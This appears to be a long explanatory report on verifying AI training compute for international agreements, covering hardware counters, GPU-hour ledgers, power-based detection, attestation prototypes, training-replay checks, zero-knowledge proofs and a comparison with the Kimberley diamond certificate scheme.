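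The simplest method is a secure counter. Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has produced or is still producing, in storage that can only count upwards. The verifier sends a fresh random number with its request for the count, so that the owner cannot send an old answer. If a chip reports 412 certificates and the developer has handed over 409, three are missing. The count does not show whether those three jobs took a minute or a month. If the owner can restart the chip with ordinary firmware, jobs run in that state add nothing to the count. One remedy is a second counter, in hardware, that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware.

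Chips could instead keep the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The owner would have to keep the chips powered continuously, and the verifier would have to confirm this. The verifier can do so by sending each chip an encrypted password at start-up and asking for it back later, because a chip that has restarted in between will have lost it. This approach needs no special storage, but every power cut and crash erases records, including those an honest owner wanted to keep.

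In compute accounting, each certificate includes the computing time its job used, and the verifier compares the sum of these times with the total the chips could have provided. An owner whose chips ran all month can then explain the whole month only by disclosing all the certificates.

With offline licensing, a chip periodically sends in its certificates and loses some of its functions unless it receives a confirmation in time. Of the four remedies, only this one also affects chips missing from the registry, since they too would stop working properly. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie with 10,000 small security blocks, each checking the licence independently. Together the blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100. The political objection is that whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's data centres by withholding them. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version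 in which a few known chips belonging to the prover issue the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so the verifier would learn of every licence but could not block any.

### A ledger of GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and cloud companies bill in this unit. In this invented example of compute accounting, a developer has 20,000 H100s and accounts for their use over a 30-day month.

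| Entry | GPU-hours | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| Capacity (20,000 chips × 720 hours) | 14,400,000 | Custody records and inspections |
| Switched off or in repair | 400,000 | Power meters and repair records |
| Switched on but idle | 500,000 | Signed records of idle time |
| Training run (8,000 chips × 700 hours) | 5,600,000 | Workload certificates |
| Answering customers | 5,000,000 | Workload certificates |
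| Experiments and safety tests | 1,100,000 | Workload certificates |
| **Unexplained** | **1,800,000** | None |

The gap is an eighth of the capacity, or 2,500 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP that month, so a hidden run on them would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within four months. The gap alone does not prove that such a run took place, because the developer may have lost some records in a crash. In that case, it should be able to produce other evidence of the work. If it cannot, the verifier knows how much computation is in doubt and can decide whether that amount matters.

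A dishonest developer could also try to close the gap by overstating how long its permitted work took. Approved firmware that times each job would prevent this. A verifier who distrusts the firmware can calculate the hours from the work itself, using a method that Baker and colleagues propose:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose the training run in the ledger performed 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the verifier thinks a competent team could reach 45% utilisation. The run then accounts for 3.7 million GPU-hours, rather than the 5.6 million it would take at 30%, and the unexplained total roughly doubles. But the developer may have run its chips at 30%. Assuming a high utilisation makes it difficult to hide computation, but it also makes inefficient developers look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers raise their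 utilisation, perhaps with compensation, and checking whether the chips' power use matches the declared work.

If a ledger is kept in FLOP, the rule also has to specify whether repeated operations count. Chips often repeat operations during training because recalculating a number can take less memory than storing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, since the first counts the operations the model needed and the second counts everything the chips did.

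The capacity side of the ledger needs evidence from outside the chips, and electricity use is the obvious candidate. Ansari pointed out in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since reported such rates. Chips that train one model together work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm, and the paper's method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. On simulated power data, it caught at least 96% of training runs hidden behind declared customer work, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the developer did not try to disguise their power use. The method needs only two power readings a second.

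Only one of eight ways to hide training defeated the method, and it involved varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. The strongest version concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this kind of hiding took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. These are good results for a cheap meter, though a real data centre may be noisier than a simulated one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) works at a finer scale, measuring the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200.

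### Three prototypes

Some working systems already issue certificates for AI jobs. AICert, an open-source tool from the company Mithril Security, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes how the server starts from a fixed software image that anyone can audit, hashes the base model and other inputs into one register, runs the training, and hashes the resulting weights into another. The TPM then signs the register values. The company's claim that such certificates contain "irrefutable proof of model provenance" is too strong, because users have to check the hashes of the inputs themselves and the training software reports the compute figure. The certificate shows which program produced that figure, but no separate meter confirms it.

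*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs that covers a model's whole history. Each step, such as cleaning the data or training, runs in a protected area of the processor and ends with a signed record of its inputs and outputs. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. The records go into a public log, built as a Merkle tree, that accepts additions but no changes. In tests, which only fine-tuned small existing models, training took less than 8% longer. *Atlas* leaves attestation of GPUs and training across many machines for future work, and it does not address physical attacks on the hardware, which a government that owns the data centre would have ample opportunity to carry out.

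EQTY Lab sells a product, Verifiable Compute, that does extend to GPUs. EQTY Lab (2024) says that it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s and H200s, creates a tamperproof record of all data and code used in training, and can halt a system that fails a mandatory check. Tina Morrison of EQTY Lab said in a talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025), that the record also covers where a job ran and who ran it. She demonstrated the product on MindEye 2, a medical imaging model, and put the overhead at 10% of the computation. In July 2025 the company announced that the product also ran on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are all the company's own claims, and the medical imaging demonstration was much smaller than a run on 16,000 chips.

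| System | What the certificate ties together | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AICert | Server software, base model, inputs, final weights | An independent measure of compute |
| Atlas | Every recorded step from data to finished model | GPU attestation, training across many machines, physical attacks |
| Verifiable Compute (company's claims) | Data, code, place, operator, output | A public demonstration on a frontier-scale run |

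The three systems certify only the jobs that someone chooses to run through them, so a company could use any of them for its permitted work and train a forbidden model on other servers. This hardly matters to a customer who wants to know how a purchased model was made, but it is the main weakness for a threshold rule, and a capacity ledger would have to account for the computation done outside these systems. Individual answers from finished models are even less well covered. *Beyond Training* found that no vendor offers a certificate linking each answer to its input and the exact weights that produced it.

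### What the verifier has to trust

Trusting a signature from an Nvidia GPU requires trusting Nvidia. The company designs the chip, publishes the golden measurements, and runs both the service that compares them with a chip's evidence and the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. A verifier can make the comparison on its own machine, but according to Intel's documentation for one such tool, the golden measurements and certificate status still come from Nvidia. If Nvidia released firmware that left certain jobs out of the log, and published that firmware's hash as a golden measurement, every check would pass.

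An American regulator overseeing an American company can probably accept this. Between rival states, each arrangement leaves one side exposed. If American laboratories run on Nvidia chips, Chinese inspectors have to assume that Nvidia and Washington are not working together. If Chinese laboratories run on Huawei chips, American inspectors have to make the same assumption about Huawei and Beijing. If Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips, the party under inspection worries instead. That worry lay behind China's questions about back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip on 31 July 2025 and demanded documents.

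The keys inside the chips are another weak point. An owner who extracts one can use any computer to sign certificates for computations that never happened. In the ledger above, the developer could fill the gap with certificates for 1.8 million GPU-hours of invented customer service, and the totals would match. Power readings might expose the false certificates, and so might an inspection that found signs of tampering.

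The security record of such hardware is worrying. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student broke Intel's TPM with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification, and that 55 vulnerabilities were found in the security features of Intel and AMD processors during 2024. Updates can fix flaws in most firmware but not in the circuits. If a circuit flaw meant replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion.

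Baker and colleagues think that rival states could overcome the lack of trust, but that doing so would be slow and expensive. The designer would disclose the plans of the chip's security section. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan the layers with an electron microscope and compare them with the plans. They would also need to check the plans for back doors. The system software could be much smaller than Linux, which has millions of lines of code, because some open-source programs for isolating jobs have only tens of thousands. The two sides could produce the reference measurements together, and the designer could revoke its own key to give up its power to approve firmware. Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware, the standard in nuclear inspections, since nobody can make a chip that resists every attack by a state.

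### How signatures age

A certificate for a model trained in 2026 may still matter in 2036. EQTY Lab says its certificates can be "independently audited at any point in the future", but a signature is good evidence only while forging it remains impractical.

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum protection by the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých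 systémů AI* reported that earlier that week the US National Security Agency had urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same change immediately.

The statement names no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether any hardware attestation scheme uses an affected one. If a scheme's signature algorithm were broken, a forger could produce new certificates and put any date on them. An inspector in 2031 who received a certificate dated March 2026 could not tell whether a chip had signed it then or a forger had made it the week before, so even genuine old certificates would be in doubt.

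Recording a certificate early in a public log protects against this. Suppose the developer publishes the certificate's hash in March 2026, in a log whose Merkle root several governments copy every day. A forger in 2031 cannot add an entry to copies that others have held for five years. If the hash function has remained secure, the entry therefore shows that the certificate existed in March 2026, when forging it was still infeasible. Atlas has a log of this kind, and EQTY Lab's 2025 announcement describes registering records on Hedera, a public ledger.

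The entry should follow the signature within hours or days, because nobody can be sure when forging first became possible. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the dates of their discoveries, and they note that laboratories outside the United States also do research. Another group may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet.

Hash functions also become less secure with age. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. AICert's documentation still has users compare some inputs by their SHA-1 hashes. A dishonest developer could in principle prepare two versions of a file with the same SHA-1 hash, train on one and show the inspector the other.

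Long-lived certificates need replaceable algorithms. Each certificate should state which algorithm it uses, and verifiers should be able to accept new ones. Before an old algorithm fails, a trusted party can re-sign the certificate and its log entry with a newer one. Re-signing later helps only if a log entry made before the failure shows which certificates are genuine.

Chips are harder to update than certificates because no update can change the program that begins secure boot, which is in read-only memory. If someone later breaks the signature algorithm this program relies on, a chip's owner could sign its own firmware and the chip would accept it as approved. New chips could reduce the risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics. A verifier would have to replace chips already in service or rely on evidence from outside them, such as power meter readings.

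## How can a verifier check a claimed training history?

A verifier who does not trust the keys inside a developer's chips can test the developer's account by repeating some of the training. Repeating all of it is impractical, because a government that did so routinely would have to spend as much on computation as every AI developer combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). Practical methods therefore repeat a small sample of the run, and their value depends on how much the verifier can infer about the rest from that sample.

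### Repeating part of a run

The check starts from a training transcript, which consists of the stored code, the data and their order, the random seeds and the checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, introduced the idea for disputes over who owns a model. A company that can produce a log leading step by step to the finished weights presumably did the training. A verifier checks the log as follows:

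1. The developer hashes its checkpoints and publishes the Merkle root, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The verifier then draws segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.
3. For each drawn segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and runs the declared code on the declared data, in the declared order.
4. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint.

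The comparison uses a relative error:

relative error = distance between the two results ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

If the weights moved a distance of 100 during the segment and the verifier's rerun ends 2 away from the developer's checkpoint, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the tolerance is higher.

A rerun can expose both hidden and invented work. If the developer secretly trained on extra data between two checkpoints, or made up the second one, a rerun from the first checkpoint on the declared data will not reproduce the second. A developer might hide work to stay under a compute threshold, or invent it to fill a gap in a ledger of GPU-hours.

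A transcript that passes also gives the run's compute without a utilisation figure, because it contains the model's size and the number of tokens.

### Why an honest rerun gives a different answer

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact result is −65,503, which this format cannot represent. The chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

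A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design and on the software. In another of the paper's examples, the same short calculation gave 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. Even repeated runs on a single GPU can differ slightly, according to *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural networks within set tolerances.

These differences accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. *Proof-of-Learning* found that they accumulate even when the data order, the model's design and the initial weights are identical. A verifier therefore cannot reproduce a long run from beginning to end, and has to check short segments within a tolerance. Honest developers fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, but a tolerance that is too loose gives a dishonest developer room to change the model.

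One way to choose the tolerance is to measure how much honest runs differ. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that pay an outside provider to adapt an existing model. Before the job starts, it runs the declared training on several types of GPU and records how far the gradients differ. Gradients are the calculated directions and sizes of the changes to the weights. *OVIG* compares gradients rather than weights because later operations can shrink traces of tampering before they reach the weights.

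In tests on ten GPUs, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results under fixed training settings. It detected every instance of four common kinds of cheating, such as skipping data or training at lower precision. A fifth attack was designed to stay within the tolerance, but this made its changes too small to manipulate the model's behaviour as intended. Checking added 14.3% to the computation. Storing evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage almost 2,000-fold. The method covers only deviations that push the gradients beyond the measured range.

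Verifiers may also be able to remove much of the numerical difference between a developer's training run and their own rerun of it. Badash and colleagues worked out the order of addition and the rounding rules inside three generations of Nvidia chips, then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The verifier needs to know which GPU model the developer used but does not need to own one. Matrix multiplication is most but not all of the work in training, and the software must also keep its own operations in a fixed order. If the approach can be extended to whole training steps, verifiers could demand an exact match.

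### Tying a history to one dataset

A rerun shows that one checkpoint follows from another, but it does not guarantee that the whole history is genuine. Researchers have shown that forged logs could pass earlier versions of these checks. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a harder problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the developer must convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. It has to withstand any computationally feasible cheat, whereas proof-of-learning has to withstand only cheats that use less computation than honest training. The stricter standard is the right one when the potential cheater is a government with a large budget and a strong motive.

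Their main defence against invented histories is a random seed that depends on the data. A seed is a number from which software generates all its supposedly random choices. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, d₁ to dₙ, and then hashes the results together with a number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is the hash function, and r is a short number the developer picks so that it can train on the same data more than once. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore both of these. So a developer cannot make up a training history and then look for data that fits it. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes of the items alone.

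Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to test every checkpoint without retraining. A model performs slightly better on text it has just trained on, an effect they measure for each item:

memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on the item

A model's memorisation of a data item peaks at the first checkpoint after training on that item and then fades. The verifier can therefore measure each checkpoint's loss (its error) on a sample of the data and check whether memorisation peaks where it should according to the transcript.

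The main experiments used a language model with 124 million weights, built to OpenAI's GPT-2 design. The researchers trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, though it seemed weaker towards the end of training.

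Using 1% of the training data, the test consistently distinguished honest segments from those in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. It could not detect additional data, because a verifier cannot test for text it doesn't know about. Rerunning the segment detected additions, both when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind and when they added 5% more data in the form of computer code. But this only works if the verifier reruns a segment that contains the additions. Additions spread over the run will turn up in a random sample of segments, and large additions in a few segments cause a visible jump in the weights, but a modest addition in a few segments could escape detection.

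The new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting reruns, but the evidence comes from small models. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The European threshold is about 1.5 million times higher. Baker and colleagues consider the fixed starting point and data order powerful defences, but note that researchers have done only limited testing of them.

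Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. The model learns from scores on answers it produces during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash in advance, and the seed defence does not work. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of their models' ability to reason.

The verifier also needs the data, weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would need hardware that can repeat segments of the original run.

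### How many segments to repeat

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate how many segments of a training run to check. The system is designed for scientists who check one another's models. A scientist can experiment freely, but before starting a run that others will check, they post a blueprint that fixes the data, the model's design, the settings and the procedure. After each epoch, or pass through the data, they publish a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. A random number generated after publication then determines which segments to check.

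The verifier trains a model from the same blueprint and reruns some of its own segments to see how much honest results vary. It sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds, with a small minimum. A separate program, the statistical judge, learns from the verifier's run what normal gradients look like and flags submissions that look different.

The chance of catching a partly fabricated run follows the same formula as random checks for missing chips, with fabricated segments in place of missing chips. If the verifier checks ten segments, a run that is 10% fabricated should pass at most 35% of the time, and a run that is half fabricated about 0.1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching the run that is 10% fabricated, the verifier must check 29 segments.

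Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of small neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The main experiment included 1,620 training runs by honest and dishonest scientists. The F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that were correct, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 out of 1 across the networks. The system rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4% for the third. It caught every run with tampered gradients or corrupted training data. It missed 31–47% of the cheats who fabricated 10% of a run, but caught all who fabricated half.

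Almost all of this protection came from the reruns. The statistical judge and two simpler detectors did little better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones, because the fabricated records reused genuine statistics. A verifier who received only summary statistics from a developer would therefore learn little about whether the training had happened.

The tolerance was also a weak point. For the image-recognition network, it varied from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. At 0.84, a rerun could miss the declared checkpoint by 84% of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. One partly fabricated segment passed because of a loose tolerance.

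Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. No verifier could afford a reference run for a frontier model, but Su and colleagues found that a short early run was enough to set their tolerance, so a full reference run may not be necessary.

It also matters when the scientist learns which segments were drawn for checking. If they learn this after each epoch, they can delete all the other segments, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed, the scientist will know when the last one has passed and can fabricate later segments knowing they won't be checked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the scientist can't predict later draws from earlier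 ones. They have not built the public ledger or tested the scheme against forgers who adapt to the reruns.

For a frontier run, saving more checkpoints would reduce the computation a verifier needs but increase the storage. If Meta had divided the Llama 3.1 405B run into 10,000 segments, a verifier would need to rerun about 300 of them, or 3% of the training, for a 95% chance of catching fabrication in 1% of the segments. That would occupy 1,024 H100s for about a month at 40% utilisation. The checkpoints would take up 8.1 million gigabytes for the weights alone. With 100,000 segments, the reruns would take about three days, but the checkpoints would need ten times the storage.

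Checking a random sample of segments can miss a large share of the computation, because a developer could do all its undeclared training between two checkpoints. A random draw of 300 segments from 10,000 would include that segment only 3% of the time. The verifier should therefore also look for unusual jumps in the weights and compare the time between published commitments with the work declared for that period. The ledger of GPU-hours limits how much undeclared work the developer could have added.

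### Checking while the run is under way

A developer can store fewer checkpoints if a checking program repeats some training steps as soon as they happen. Liu and Sharma (2026) built such a program in *Training Witnesses*. For every step, it records a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It links these records into a signed chain and repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. Anyone with the chain and the finished model can check that they match, and can ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

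Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the 2-billion-weight model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It detected almost every addition, removal or substitution of data large enough to matter for known poisoning attacks, in which someone plants data to corrupt a model. The memorisation test could not reliably detect additions in the same experiments.

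But the checking program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make it hard to copy or alter, and they assume that the developer cannot get past the disguise. That assumption may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, but it is a poor one for a state laboratory with months to study the program. Using hardware signatures instead would bring back the question of who controls the chips' keys.

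### Proofs that keep the model secret

Rerunning segments usually means showing someone the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it is a piece of data that lets a verifier confirm that a computation followed agreed rules without seeing the private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that it trained a model on committed data with less than 10^25 FLOP and disclose nothing else.

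The obstacle has been the extra computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the usual overhead of producing compact proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times. If run time grew by the same factor, the idealised 68-day Llama run would take about 93,000 years.

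Existing systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed. They use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer first has to convert the model's floating-point calculations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than those in most earlier work. But the proofs covered how the model computed its answers, not how it was trained, and they still took a lot of computation.

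Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a four-stage design that would make proofs practical by requiring them only for small parts of the run that an auditor picks.

The developer commits in advance to the design, dataset and initial weights by publishing a hash of them, and it can add a limit, such as a maximum total FLOP. The auditor then picks random items from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed design. This shows that the published hash corresponds to a computation the cluster can perform.

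In **network observation**, an outside device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between the machines. A weaker version uses a network card that signs its own records.

At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer of the model and add the results to a public chain. The developer also keeps recent copies of the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, copies from the last 100 steps would take up 81,000 gigabytes.

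The auditor picks a training step, a set of values within it and random positions in that set. The developer reloads the weights, repeats the computation and feeds the values to a proof program, which checks them against the earlier hashes and recalculates only the entries at the chosen positions. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the model's weights or design. If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random picks miss them all is about 1 in 10^20.

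For a threshold rule, the most useful feature is a running total:

FLOP after this step = FLOP after the previous step + FLOP in this step

The proof fails if the total exceeds the limit the developer declared in advance. The design also makes the total hard to understate. If the developer trains on twice the declared amount of data, seven random checks of the training inputs have a 99% chance of exposing it. Extra training steps would appear as extra exchanges in the network record, which an auditor could count.

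The estimated overhead on training is about 2–10%. Most of it comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, because the proofs require an exact match. The researchers measured this part of the overhead at 1.6–8.2% on a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5–1.5%. The estimates are for Llama 3.1 405B, so they extrapolate from a much smaller experiment.

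The estimate of 5 × 10^5 applies to systems that prove the computation in full, while the new figure of 2–10% covers the developer's extra work during training and excludes the proofs, so the difference doesn't mean that proofs have become hundreds of thousands of times more efficient. Proving one full step, even with sampling inside it, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. At that rate, proving every step of a 100,000-step run would take 80 years. The auditor would instead issue about 10,600 challenges, most of them tiny, for around $326,000, or 0.33% of an assumed $100 million training budget. Checking only a compute limit could cost $15,000–25,000.

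Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how each weight should change, was done correctly. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The 36-month estimate therefore looks more like a target that depends on several research results than an engineering schedule.

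The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from its main dataset. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or the many frontier models, including DeepSeek-V3, that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The network device cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server. Even on an honest run of this size, the researchers expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, which an auditor would have to tell apart from tampering.

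Proofs for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, are closer to practical use because they cover far less computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) generate proofs for a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The final proof was about 4–6 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in under 200 milliseconds. The system uses approximate arithmetic, which slightly worsened the model's predictions. VeriLoRA, a similar system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, needed about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. These proofs start from an existing model, so they do not cover the much larger computation that produced it.

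### When each record must be made

Most of these methods need something from the developer before the first training step, which limits their use on runs that began before anyone asked for evidence.

| Method | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning, *Proof-of-Learning* | Nothing published | Checkpoints, data order and settings | Verifier reruns segments |
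| Proof-of-training-data, Choi and colleagues | Seed derived from the hashed dataset | Checkpoints, data order and seeds | Verifier receives the transcript, tests memorisation and reruns segments |
| Replay with a measured tolerance, Su and colleagues | Public starting model, data, procedure and tolerance | Checkpoints and other training state at the end of each interval | Provider publishes commitments, then verifiers rerun random intervals |
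| SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues | Public blueprint | Gradient statistics, and a Merkle root of checkpoints after each epoch | Verifier applies the statistical judge and reruns drawn segments, using its own reference run |
| Signed record with replay, Liu and Sharma | Initial weights and a fixed update procedure | Signed fingerprint of every update, with about 1% repeated | Verifier checks the chain against the final model |
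| Zero-knowledge proof of pre-training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Hashes of design, data and initial weights, any FLOP limit, then proof of one test step | Hashes of intermediate values, outside network record, stored weights | Developer proves the steps an auditor picks, which can also happen during the run |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning, Akgül and colleagues | Public starting model and commitment to the dataset | Record of data batches and weight updates | Developer combines the step proofs into one certificate |

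## How would countries notify one another and check each other's certificates?

A government can order a company on its own territory to hand over checkpoints, and it can send inspectors if the company refuses, but it has no such power abroad. For foreign chips and training runs, it has to rely on certificates that another government issued or supervised, and it needs a way to find out when one is wrong. The rough diamond trade has had a procedure for this since 2003, and both its rules and its failures are instructive.

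### How a diamond certificate travels

The Kimberley Process is an agreement among governments to keep "conflict diamonds", which rebel groups sell to pay for wars, out of legal trade. Its 60 participants represent 86 states, because the EU counts as one participant. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with each other, and every shipment between them needs a certificate. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which put the scheme into EU law, defines an exporting authority as a body that a participant designates to validate certificates for shipments leaving its territory. An importing authority checks the certificates when shipments arrive.

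The British government guidance *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process* describes how Britain checks imports. The importer files a customs declaration and supplies the certificate on request. Customs officers may open the parcel, sometimes with expert valuers present. If everything is in order, they release the diamonds and pass the certificate to the Government Diamond Office, which sends a formal confirmation to the exporting country. If the confirmation never arrives, the exporting authority knows that the parcel has gone astray or that someone forgot the paperwork.

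The importing country's confirmation has to describe the goods. Sierra Leone's certificate of 2000, an early model for the Kimberley Process, had a section in which the importing country entered the certificate number, weight and value, according to MID Diamonds' *Lack of uniformity of Kimberley Process certificates a result of history*. If the importing country sent back only the number, the exporting authority could not tell whether half the stones had disappeared on the way.

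EU law also links each diamond certificate to the one before it. An authority should issue an export certificate only if there is conclusive evidence that the diamonds entered under a certificate. A chip's custody record works the same way, since each holder's entry depends on the previous holder's.

In the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* (2025), participants recorded 34,952 certificates on export in 2024 and 34,482 on import, a shortfall of 470, or 1.3%. The summary gives no reason for the gap. Parcels still in transit are probably not the main one. A parcel that leaves in March and arrives in April adds to the next quarter's imports, so such delays should largely cancel out over a year, yet imports fell short in all four quarters, by 163, 79, 119 and 109. Trade was also shrinking, which should have pushed imports above exports as parcels from earlier, busier months arrived.

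Missing import records seem a more likely explanation than 470 vanished parcels, but the totals alone can't confirm it. Totals can also hide errors, because if one country fails to record an import and another counts one twice, the two mistakes cancel out. An investigator has to match certificates one by one. The scheme does have a working group on statistics, which analyses production and trade data for anomalies, according to the Kimberley Process's *KP Governance*.

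### Where the diamond scheme fails

A Kimberley certificate rules out only conflict diamonds, which the scheme defines as diamonds used to finance rebel movements. Violence by a government's own forces falls outside that definition. In 2008 Zimbabwean soldiers killed miners in the Marange diamond fields. The participants nevertheless approved exports from Marange in November 2011, and Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to start the scheme, left it the following month. Participants decide by consensus, so a government that a wider definition would put under suspicion can block the change.

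An AI certificate could likewise be accurate but irrelevant if algorithms improved and the countries that benefit from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP refused to lower it.

Another problem is that certificates issued in trading centres may not show where the diamonds were mined. The United Arab Emirates mines no diamonds, but in 2024 it received 5,284 certificates and issued 15,305. Dealers there legitimately sort large parcels and divide them into smaller ones. But once they mix stones from several countries, the new certificate no longer has to name a country of origin. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, presented more openness about origin as a way to prepare the scheme for the future in *Provenance transparency together with digitalization mark a significant step* (2024).

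Diamond certificates also look different from country to country. World Diamond Council's *WDC Newsletter 43* traces this to a deliberately vague United Nations resolution of 2000, after which South Africa, Australia, Russia, Canada and others designed their own formats. Customs officers can learn to read several layouts. Giving countries the same freedom with compute certificates would cause more trouble, because two countries with different counting rules could send accurate notifications that disagree.

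The diamond scheme is weakest when the first certificate is issued. Many diamonds come from small informal diggings, and a smuggler can get a genuine certificate for a stone if an official believes a false account of its origin. After rebels seized power in the Central African Republic in 2013, the scheme suspended the country's exports, and it allowed some to resume in 2015. During a suspension, a smuggler can carry stones into a neighbouring country and export them as local production. This kind of fraud is harder with chips, because a chip with its own key cannot easily pass for one from another shipment.

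### What would cross the border

Suppose an American company ships 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The American authority signs a certificate that names the sender, the receiver, the site and the type of chip, and includes a Merkle root of the 1,000 chip identities. It sends a copy to its Malaysian counterpart before the plane leaves. At the data centre, an inspector has each chip sign a random number, gets 992 valid signatures, and reports which identities are present. The two authorities now know which eight chips to look for, and can ask the carrier, the customs warehouse and the buyer about them.

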